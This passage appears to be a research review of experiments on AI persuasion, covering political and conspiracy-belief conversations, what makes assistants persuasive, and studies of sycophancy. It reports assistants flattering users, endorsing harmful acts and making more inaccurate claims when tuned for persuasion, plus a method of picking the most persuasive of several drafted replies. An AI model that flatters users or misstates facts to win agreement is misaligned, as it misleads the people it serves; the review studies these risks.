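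The conversations appear to have worked mainly by correcting mistaken beliefs about the other party. On a five-point scale of support for environmentally friendly consumption, Republicans averaged 3.7, but Democrats guessed so low that they thought the average Republican was opposed. The assistant also understated Republican support, with a score of 3.1, but it was closer to the truth than the Democrats were. An inaccurate portrayal of the other side can therefore make people's beliefs more accurate. It could also harm someone who starts with a fairer picture, and Republicans, whose initial guesses about Democrats were better, did gain less accuracy and less warmth.

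Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, varied an assistant's party and its opinion separately in an experiment with 1,983 Americans. People whose assistant played the other party but agreed with them on an issue felt 4.3 points warmer towards that party than people whose assistant agreed with them and played their own party. Their position on the issue did not measurably change. Warmer feelings towards the other party should therefore not count as evidence that an assistant has changed anyone's political views.

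### Whether people act differently

Answering a questionnaire commits people to nothing, and until recently it was unclear whether AI could persuade them to take consequential actions, as Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) note. They tested this in two preregistered experiments with 14,779 people, in which assistants tried to change behaviour as well as attitudes.

Lira Luttges and colleagues had 1,069 people talk with an assistant for five minutes, then choose between talking for three minutes with an actual supporter of the other party and spending three minutes reflecting on their own death. Participants had to do whichever they picked. Of those who had debated cats and dogs, 61% chose the political conversation, compared with 67% of those who had discussed immigration with an assistant playing the other side. The difference is small and only moderately secure (p = 0.025), but it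 is harder to attribute to politeness than a rating on a scale would be.

Evidence on whether these conversations change what people do with their money is mixed. Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants discuss a real donation with an AI or human adviser, or decide without advice. Participants judged the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups. How convincing people find an assistant may therefore be a poor predictor of what they will do.

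By contrast, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI models with champion debaters and professional canvassers. The AI raised more real money for charity and, according to Tadepalli, moved views about 5 points further than the experts did. The result may differ from Cheung's because the assistants had different jobs, since an adviser helps someone reach a decision and a persuader tries to secure a particular one. The studies also differed in other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation.

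### How much of the effect remains

The effects fade at very different speeds.

| Study | What changed | Time until the later survey | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DebunkBot (2024) | Belief in a conspiracy theory | Two months | The 20% reduction |
| Lin and colleagues | Preference between candidates | Several weeks | About one-third |
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Warmth towards the other party | One week | About a tenth to a fifth |
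| Kim and colleagues | Warmth towards the other party | At least four weeks | No detectable effect |

PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* gives the figure for voters. By that figure, the Trump supporters who moved almost four points towards Harris would keep a little over one point of that shift. In the five-minute study of warmth, the 9.8-point gap shrank to 1.0 point after a week, and that remaining point could be due to chance. A second method, which ranks people's answers because so many were at or near zero, estimates that 21% of the gap remained.

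Changes in belief about a specific factual claim seem to last longer than changes in feeling about a party or candidate. This may be because nothing in an ordinary week contradicts a good explanation of why a building collapsed, while the news gives partisans new reasons to dislike the other side every day. Consistent with this, a later correction reversed newly planted conspiracy beliefs, which shows that the next good argument can undo a conversation's effect. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, a report from the ADL, which campaigns against antisemitism and supported the trial, also describes a lasting reduction. But the studies differ in topic, length and method, and no experiment has tested this explanation directly.

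An effect could also appear to fade if people's first answers were given partly out of politeness to the researchers. Kim and colleagues presented their follow-up as an unrelated study, which removed most of the reason to be polite. The warmth had gone by then, but their data cannot show whether a real feeling had faded or people had stopped being polite. The two-month DebunkBot result is less open to this doubt, because few people would still be answering out of politeness after that long, though some may have remembered their earlier answer and tried to be consistent.

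### People who resist, and the communities they return to

The average 20% reduction in belief includes people whose beliefs did not change and a few whom the conversation annoyed. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, read DebunkBot's transcripts to find out why. Some participants dismissed the chatbot as naive, and one complained that it took anything written down as the truth. Another wrote, "I can't argue with a computer." Some thought liberals had programmed every chatbot. Wardle and colleagues worry that such people may have left with stronger beliefs and a lower opinion of AI in general.

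The transcripts cannot show whether the conversation made some believers more certain. A believer who ends it angry might have given the same rating without it, so detecting an increase would require a comparison with similar people in the control group. The overall average does show that any increases in certainty did not outweigh the decreases.

Their broader criticism is that these trials treat persuasion as a short-term change in one person, caused by a single exposure. Each conversation unfolds differently, so the researchers do not fully control the treatment. People also have their own ideas about what a chatbot is and whose interests it serves. These ideas vary between communities and cultures, but nearly all of the trials have been in English and in rich countries. Random assignment only partly solves the problem of control. It gives a sound estimate of the average effect of talking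 to a particular assistant with particular instructions, but that estimate may not hold for another model, prompt or country.

*AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which conversations reduced belief whether or not participants recognised their partner as an AI. Deference to a supposedly all-knowing computer is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though the result does not explain why some people distrusted the machine so strongly.

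Wardle and colleagues' criticism can be taken further. Many conspiracy theories circulate among friends, relatives and online groups, and someone who gives one up may have to disagree with all of them. A survey taken minutes after a conversation measures belief before people face that pressure. DebunkBot's participants took their last survey after two months back among their friends and feeds, and the average reduction in belief persisted. That average could still hide a difference between people who had picked up a theory from a video and people whose friendships depended on it. People who privately report less belief in a theory may also still repeat it to others.

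## What makes conversation with an assistant persuasive

The assistants that persuaded people more than a campaign video in Chen and colleagues' experiment also had more time to do so. Conversation itself may be persuasive, or assistants may simply present more facts. The distinction matters when comparing assistants with search engines and social media feeds, because web pages and posts can also present facts, but without a conversation.

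### Conversation compared with a written message

In the largest test so far, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found a clear advantage for conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked with a model that argued for it, and rated it again. They could leave after two exchanges without losing pay, but they stayed for an average of seven, over nine minutes.

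Other participants read a 200-word argument written by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. In the journal version of their paper, Hackenburg and colleagues report that these texts moved views by 6.1 and 6.9 points, respectively. Conversations with the same models moved views 2.9 and 3.6 points more than the texts did, so reading had about two-thirds of the effect of conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues give the advantage of conversation as 41% and 52%, although their own figures imply 48% for the first.

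The comparison does not isolate the effect of dialogue, because nine minutes of conversation can contain far more argument than a 200-word text. A longer text might have been as persuasive as the conversation.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for conversation. They ran two experiments with 3,681 Americans, one on immigration and one on teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 tried to change each person's view in one of four ways:

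- a generic written argument
- a written argument tailored to the person's background and views
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued its case
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it drew out the person's own doubts and supplied no arguments.

These treatments typically moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, though the interview had no reliable effect on views about immigration. Neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly more persuasive than the generic argument.

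The two results conflict less than they seem to. Argyle and colleagues estimated that they could reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.5 points. If a generic argument moves people by 3 points, an advantage of 41% to 52% would add 1.2 to 1.6 points, which their experiments could easily have missed.

The experiments also differed in length, model and topic. Argyle and colleagues used GPT-4, an older model, in treatments that lasted a few minutes at most, and many Americans had already taken sides on both issues. The model's main arguments were much the same in all the formats, so the conversations may have added turns without adding much information. The interview, which added no information, was generally the least persuasive format.

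In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) later adapted the DebunkBot procedure to compare a conversation with a single personalized message. Some of the 903 American participants discussed their conspiracy theory with GPT-5.2, while others received one message from the model that answered their reasons for believing it. Compared with a chat about an unrelated subject, the conversation reduced belief by 13.1 points out of 100 and the message by 10.3. The message was therefore about 79% as effective as the conversation, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. Most of the effect did not depend on back-and-forth, though it may add something.

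### A list of facts after two shootings

Written text was much less persuasive than conversation in experiments run soon after two attacks. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) studied theories about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 (472 people) and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 people). Within eleven days of each attack, people who suspected a conspiracy discussed their suspicions with a model that tried to change their minds, read a list of the known facts, or chatted about something else.

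The conversations reduced belief in people's own theories by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment, relative to the unrelated chat. These reductions were 5.6 and 6.5 points larger than those from the list, so the list reduced belief by only about 1 point in each experiment.

Everyone received the same list, whatever they believed, whereas the single message in *Just the Facts* answered each reader's own reasons. Someone who thinks that the police covered up a killing learns little from a general account of the day. The large gap between the conversation and the list is therefore evidence that a reply persuades by fitting the reader's theory, but only weak evidence that dialogue itself persuades.

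Facts were scarce after the assassination attempt on Trump, since the gunman had left no manifesto and investigators knew little about the motive. The model relied less on facts and reasoning than in conversations about older conspiracy theories, and more on urging caution, asking questions and pointing to credible sources. Belief still fell by 7 points. The model can apparently reduce belief somewhat by showing that a theory lacks evidence, even when it has no better explanation. However, the conversations did no better than the list at raising trust in the official account of either attack.

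It is unclear whether this caution carried over to later events. When a second gunman targeted Trump two months later, the odds of saying that the truth would be hidden from most people were about half as high among people who had had the debunking conversation. A similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment, after an attack on a church in Michigan, found no difference in conspiracy beliefs about that attack. The Kirk follow-up deserves more weight because it was preregistered and larger.

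### What made some assistants more persuasive than others

In their three experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what makes one assistant more persuasive than another. The table shows how many points each change added on the 100-point scale, where a typical conversation moved people by about 9 points.

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
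| Selecting the most persuasive replies, open models | 2.3 |
| Selecting the most persuasive replies, commercial models | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 in place of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

The first row comes from comparing 17 models of very different sizes. Larger models were more persuasive when researchers had given them all the same conversational training, but size had no clear relationship with persuasiveness among models that companies had trained in their own ways. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, yet the newer one was much more persuasive, so post-training can matter more than a tenfold increase in computing power.

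Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would move the user. At each turn the assistant drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the older GPT-4o. A group with modest resources could therefore build a persuasive assistant without relying on a large company's model or its safeguards. Training models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations did not make them reliably more persuasive.

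The researchers also gave the models one of eight strategy instructions, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, citing what other people think, or listening at length before arguing. The instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to moral values and listening at length did worse than the basic instruction.

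Giving the model information about the user made it very little more persuasive. The researchers gave it the user's initial opinion and reasons, and in later versions also age, party and other details, but no method added more than 1 point. Results were similar for written messages. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no significant advantage for GPT-4 messages tailored to the reader, and neither did Argyle and colleagues.

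This is compatible with the conspiracy experiments, where it was important to fit the argument to the believer. In a political experiment, the model is given the policy it has to defend, so even a generic argument is on the right subject. A conspiracy believer may hold any of hundreds of theories, and a model cannot rebut the theory without information about which one it is.

### Whether information explains the effect

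The successful changes tended to make the assistant state more facts. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Comparing the eight strategies, they found that each additional claim went with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the versions they tested. This does not prove that the claims caused the persuasion, because an instruction to use evidence also changes the tone and structure of an assistant's replies.

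*Just the Facts* provides more direct evidence. In a separate experiment with 1,290 people, Costello and colleagues removed possible sources of persuasion one at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Persuasive aim announced beforehand | 9.1 |
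| Told to avoid facts and reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly weaker than the standard one. The second row matters for ordinary use because it suggests that an assistant can change a belief by supplying relevant evidence against it, even without being told to persuade.

In the third row, shorter replies cut the number of claims per conversation by about a third, from 26 to 18, with no sign that they were less persuasive. This fits poorly with the idea that the number of claims alone makes an assistant persuasive. Someone who believes a particular theory for two or three reasons may need good answers to those reasons and gain little from a dozen more facts. On a broad policy question, by contrast, more claims give the assistant more chances to make one that the listener finds convincing. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

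### The cost in accuracy

Overall, the fact-checking system in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments rated 81% of the assistants' claims as accurate. But the methods that made assistants more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

| Model | Accurate claims when told to use facts | Accurate claims with other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
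| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

The share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower for the newer, more persuasive version of GPT-4o than for the older one. The researchers then selected the combinations of model, training and instructions they expected to be most persuasive, and these shifted people's views by 15.9 points. Assistants using these combinations made an average of 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average conversation.

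The false claims do not seem to have made these assistants more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, and it became no more persuasive. That test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But in the broader data, false claims also had no extra association with persuasion after the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A likelier explanation for the false claims is that a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of ones it can state reliably.

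Developers may be able to make persuasive assistants more accurate. Training on successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points without making the models less persuasive. Accuracy probably reduces persuasion more when the assistant has to defend something false, as it did for the models that promoted conspiracy theories.

Users are poorly placed to enforce accuracy themselves. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. People were as likely to feel they had learned a lot from false claims as from true ones.

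### Assistants against debaters and canvassers

That study, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. The researchers randomly matched participants with an AI model or a human persuader for a text conversation about one of ten British policy questions, without telling them which it was. They gave the models the instruction that had worked best in the 2025 experiments, which was to use information. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved people's views, compared with a neutral chat.

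| Persuader | Background or restriction | Effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | Recruited online, with no practice | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | Roughly the best tenth of 1,154 entrants | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better at major competitions | 8.3 |
| Coached debaters | Eight further hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
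| Restricted AI | Human speed and message length | About 9.7 |
| Unrestricted AI | No limits | About 13 |

The human experts had strong incentives to do well. The debaters helped choose the questions, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations, but it did not reliably improve their results. No individual in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

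The AI's messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, compared with 54 words and a minute and a half for the debaters. When the researchers had the AI write messages of about the debaters' length and wait as long as they did, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6).

The restriction cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. People's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how understood they felt fell by only 7 points, and they rated the restricted AI as more human. Conversations lasted nearly as many turns as they did without the restriction, so people leaving early doesn't explain why the AI lost its effect. These results fit the explanation that the AI is more persuasive because it gives people more information.

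Still, the number of claims cannot be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies an increase from about 3 to 4.6. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but only tied with them in persuasiveness. The debaters may have chosen better arguments or adapted them more closely to the listener. The restriction also changed speed, length and number of claims together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most.

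In the fourth experiment, the AI and the canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence, although the canvassers' firm had been fundraising for that charity for years. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

The effects on political views shrank as well. Five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, so the decline seems to continue well beyond the follow-ups in most studies. The remaining 1.9 points are still evidence of some real change, because politeness is unlikely to explain them after so long.

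These results apply to text conversations between strangers, which favor an AI that can write 300 words in under a second. The human persuaders also had to type every message, because the researchers disabled pasting. The gap could be smaller, or reversed, when people speak face to face.

### Detail and confidence

UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote four times as many sentences as human persuaders. It also gave practical details, such as vegan brands to try or universities to consider, while the humans were better at asking questions. Practical details may affect decisions more than beliefs, because they remove an obstacle to acting.

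Assistants also tend to sound sure of themselves. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that AI persuaders expressed more conviction and hedged less than paid humans, and suggests that this made them seem more knowledgeable. The contest with debaters and canvassers offers little support for this explanation. The AI hedged less than the humans but also used fewer emphatic words, and adjusting for both did not reduce its lead. Confident wording may help an assistant, but the volume of information explains more of the difference.

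### Whether it matters that the speaker is a machine

People might trust an AI because it seems neutral, or dismiss it because it is a machine. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this by telling some of their 955 participants that they would talk with an AI and others that they would talk with an expert, although GPT-4o wrote all the replies. Conspiracy beliefs fell by about 10 points and other poorly supported beliefs, such as pseudoscientific ones, by about 5. The label made no detectable difference to either drop.

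The deception only partly worked. Of the people who expected an expert, 45% later described their partner in clearly human terms, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. The result did not change when those who suspected an AI were left out, though people who see through a deception may differ from others.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which the label did matter. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking with a chatbot and others with a fellow participant. Those who believed they were talking with a chatbot argued back less and were more persuaded. Tomaino suggests that they saw little point in arguing because they thought of an AI's position as fixed.

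*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. People contradicted AI persuaders in 29% of the conversations the researchers classified, and human persuaders in 39%. But human persuaders took part in only one of the four experiments, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Boissin and colleagues compared an AI with an expert, whereas Tomaino compared one with an ordinary participant. People may find arguing with an expert as pointless as arguing with a machine, in which case both results could be right. The topics also differed, since evidence can settle whether a conspiracy theory is true but not when someone should exercise. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots succeed despite people's perception of them as AI, which suggests that the AI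 label can be a handicap. These studies do not show that being a machine generally makes a source more persuasive.

### Warnings and perceived bias

A warning can weaken an assistant's influence, particularly if it presents the assistant as a political opponent. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1, instructed to remain truthful, tried to correct the belief in three rounds of conversation.

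Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of the warning also linked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to that party and showed him with one of its leading politicians. Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale without a warning and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, with the strongest one. Among people who had held the belief strongly, the strongest warning reduced the share who completely reversed their view from 34% to 22%.

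The true reduction may be larger than 28%. Every group had the corrective conversation, so part of the 1.20 points could come from people giving milder answers the second time they were asked. If this accounts for 0.2 points in each group, the conversation itself accounts for 1.0 point without a warning and 0.66 with one, a reduction of 34%.

People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, the opposite of what Tomaino found among people who thought arguing with an AI was pointless. The increase fits the idea that people are harder to persuade when they argue back. However, DiGiuseppe and Robison randomly assigned the warnings, not the arguing, so they cannot show that the arguing caused the resistance.

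Simply telling people that the assistant intends to persuade them seems to have less effect. In *Just the Facts*, this reduced the average fall in belief from 10.9 points to 9.1. The difference could be due to chance, but the uncertainty interval also includes a reduction of about 6 points, more than half of the effect. General distrust of AI only partly protected people from persuasion. In three experiments that Costello and colleagues combined, the conversations still reduced belief by 10.7 points among people with fairly low trust in AI.

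Warnings about bias also do harm when the assistant is right. DiGiuseppe and Robison's assistant was correcting mistakes, so the people who resisted it kept more of their misconceptions. Experience with an assistant might guide people better than a blanket warning. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, people complied less and less with a deceptive AI over a series of questions but kept complying with a truthful one.

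### What search pages and feeds lack

A search engine can give access to more facts than any assistant would include in a conversation, but the reader has to choose the pages, find the relevant passages and work out how they bear on a particular doubt. An assistant does this and presents the result as a single argument. The fact list in the assassination experiments was accurate, relevant and the same for everyone, like a good web page, and it barely changed people's beliefs.

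An AI summary closes part of this gap by assembling the facts into one answer. The success of the single tailored message suggests that a summary could be almost as persuasive as a conversation if it addressed the reader's reasons for their belief. A follow-up question can bring out those reasons, which a short search query seldom reveals.

These advantages mainly apply when an assistant is responding to a particular belief or arguing for a position. When people only wanted to look something up, the British trial found no clear difference in how much they learned with or without an assistant.

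Social media feeds lack more of these advantages. Most posts are too short for a detailed case, and few answer the reader's own objections. Many political posts come from people whose side is obvious, and that kind of cue weakened ChatGPT's influence in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment. Readers can also see other users dispute a post in the replies.

A feed, however, can return to the same subject every day without requiring a 14-minute conversation. It also carries messages from friends and from accounts people have followed for years. The human persuaders in the contests with AI were all strangers to the people they tried to persuade, so those results do not show that an assistant would be more persuasive than someone the user already trusts.

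## Experiments on assistants that agree with their users

In most of the persuasion experiments, researchers instructed the assistant to argue against something the user believed. By default, assistants often agree with the user instead. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. It could harden users' existing views, or it could leave those views unchanged, so that users only miss a correction. The experiments so far only partly support the idea that sycophancy hardens views, although much of the alarm about it is based on that assumption.

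An assistant can agree with a factual claim, such as "Nice is the capital of France". It can endorse an opinion, for instance by giving someone who favours a policy only the arguments for it. It can also approve of something the user did, such as making a friend wait out of spite. Researchers can check factual agreement against an answer key, but they need another standard for opinions and conduct, usually what other people would say.

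In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count only inappropriate agreement, where the assistant goes along with a claim it should have corrected or qualified.

### Why training can reward agreement

Part of an assistant's training uses human ratings. People compare two answers and pick the better one, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Training then pushes the assistant towards answers that this model scores highly. If raters even slightly prefer answers that agree with them, the assistant will tend to agree with users more.

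Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found early evidence that, other things being equal, raters were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs. They described pairs of answers that the AI company Anthropic had used for training by 23 features, and estimated how each feature affected the rater's choice.

The problem became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering and caused a public backlash. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), cites two OpenAI posts about the episode.

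Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work at Meta, retested the explanation on three sets of human ratings. For each pair of answers, they checked whether the one people preferred was more or less agreeable than the other. The table shows the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable, in percentage points.

| What the user had claimed | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
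|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 10.6 | 8.6 | 1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | 14.5 | 14.2 | 4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | 14.7 | 19.6 | 3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | 3.4 | 23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This fits Anthropic's data but not Chatbot Arena's, where the preference was stronger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. Chatbot Arena collects votes from its users, while Anthropic paid people to judge answers as if they had written the requests. People may value agreement more when the opinion is their own.

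Developers also use AI models to rate answers, and the rating instructions can accidentally reward agreement. The Meta team asked a model to write grading rules for "social harmony", and the rules rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team then trained a small model on similar rules for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy. It agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for versions trained on the opposite rules. The difference is small, especially since the team chose values that seemed likely to produce it.

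### How often assistants agree

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models with people. When asked for general advice, people endorsed what the asker had done or planned to do in 39% of cases, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher on average. The models also endorsed 47% of statements about potentially harmful acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature, and sided with 51% of people whom users of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong.

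The study reports that AI affirms users 49% more often than people do. This figure appears to be the average of three percentage-point gaps (48, 51 and 47), so it is better read as a difference in percentage points than as a relative increase.

Two features of the method make the results harder to interpret. The rates for advice and harmful acts count only answers that clearly approved or disapproved. For the typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 answers to requests for advice did so. In the Reddit test, the models had to choose one of two verdicts, according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title. A model that answered at random would have sided with about half of the posters, so a rate of 51% shows poor agreement with the forum but not necessarily a bias towards the user. To detect that bias, the researchers would also need to know how often the models blamed people the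 forum had cleared.

These models date from 2025 or earlier. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to invite undue agreement. The newest models included Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models. Sycophancy is therefore avoidable, and a result from one model may not apply to another.

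Giving the models a one-paragraph profile of the user raised the rate by an average of 7 points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for the older GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, which suggests the models were responding to details about the person they were addressing. This finding is relevant to assistants that store memories of their users, although the test profiles were synthetic and more explicit than many real memories would be.

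The models also agreed more with users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. Without a profile, the average agreement rate was 34.2% for these users and 14.0% for those who sounded open to disagreement. The models therefore gave less correction to the people least likely to look for it elsewhere.

### Effects on opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) provides the main evidence that agreement from a chatbot hardens political views. In three experiments, 3,285 people discussed one of four political topics with either a sycophantic chatbot, which validated their beliefs, or a disagreeable one, which challenged them. Brief conversations with the sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbots also made people more likely to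 think they were better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

Rathje and colleagues attribute the change in attitudes to the one-sided facts the chatbots presented. Validation explained why people enjoyed the conversations, but not why their attitudes changed. An assistant could therefore make someone's views more extreme without compliments, by giving them only evidence that supports those views.

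These effects came from chatbots that researchers had deliberately made sycophantic or disagreeable. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that Rathje and colleagues found no effect from standard models. The experiments are good evidence of what a very sycophantic assistant could do, but much weaker evidence that ordinary assistants already do it.

*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) tested how slant and flattery separately affect attitudes to ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates instead of choosing just one. Participants received information either for or against the system, in either a neutral or a highly flattering tone. The slant had a strong effect on their attitudes. Flattery had a smaller effect of its own, and people who already knew about ranked-choice voting were less affected by both.

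In that experiment the slant did not depend on what the participant already thought, so the result concerns flattery as a style of delivery, which could accompany any argument, welcome or unwelcome. Like Rathje and colleagues' analysis, it suggests that an assistant's choice of information affects opinions more than its compliments do. It is also consistent with the British trial, in which prompting the assistant to be sycophantic did not detectably harm factual learning.

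*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found less difference between more and less sycophantic assistants. Participants changed their opinion rating in about 37% of discussions, with no clear difference between assistant styles (p = 0.67). Their confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, also with no clear difference between styles. However, people who talked with an assistant set up to be objective moved further towards disagreeing with the statement they discussed than people who used the baseline version. Measuring only how often people change their minds can therefore miss an effect on the direction of change.

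### Decisions after agreeable advice

Conlon and Schwardmann compared sycophantic advice with no advice, which few other studies have done. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, including how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and whether to support a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided alone, after a chat with an ordinary assistant, or after a chat with one instructed to be more sycophantic.

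The ordinary assistant was already sycophantic. It gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, and it was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. Yet users who began on opposite sides ended 0.22 SD closer together than people who decided alone. If such advice hardens views, they should have ended further apart.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Without advice, adventurous people might invest £80 of a £100 budget and cautious people £40. After talking with an assistant that mostly supports their instincts but also mentions the expected return, they might invest £75 and £45. Each group has heard more praise than criticism of its plan, yet the gap between the groups has fallen from £40 to £30.

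The evidence suggests that information caused the convergence. Choices moved closer together when the assistant stated more objective facts and gave a larger share of opposing arguments. On questions with a correct answer, the assistant improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that flattery made criticism easier to accept, or that extra thinking time explained the result.

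The assistant with stronger instructions to be sycophantic brought people together less than the ordinary one did, but it did not push them detectably further apart than having no advice (p = 0.34). Of 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that AI advice would push people apart.

The ordinary assistant in this experiment was about as sycophantic as the average of 102 other models from 17 companies, and the researchers found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. The result should therefore apply to more than one model. But the researchers measured people's choices rather than their beliefs. Many of the decisions were also economic problems that people had not faced before, so they had less reason to want agreement than someone asking about abortion or a quarrel with their sister.

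### Approval after a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues studied personal conflicts in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of that person's actions. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds of messages.

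Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows the approving assistant's effect relative to the disapproving one, with 95% intervals.

| Experiment | Sense of being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying tone (804 people) | 2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
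| Imagined dispute, varying the stated author (801 people) | 1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Real conflict, live chat (800 people) | 1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

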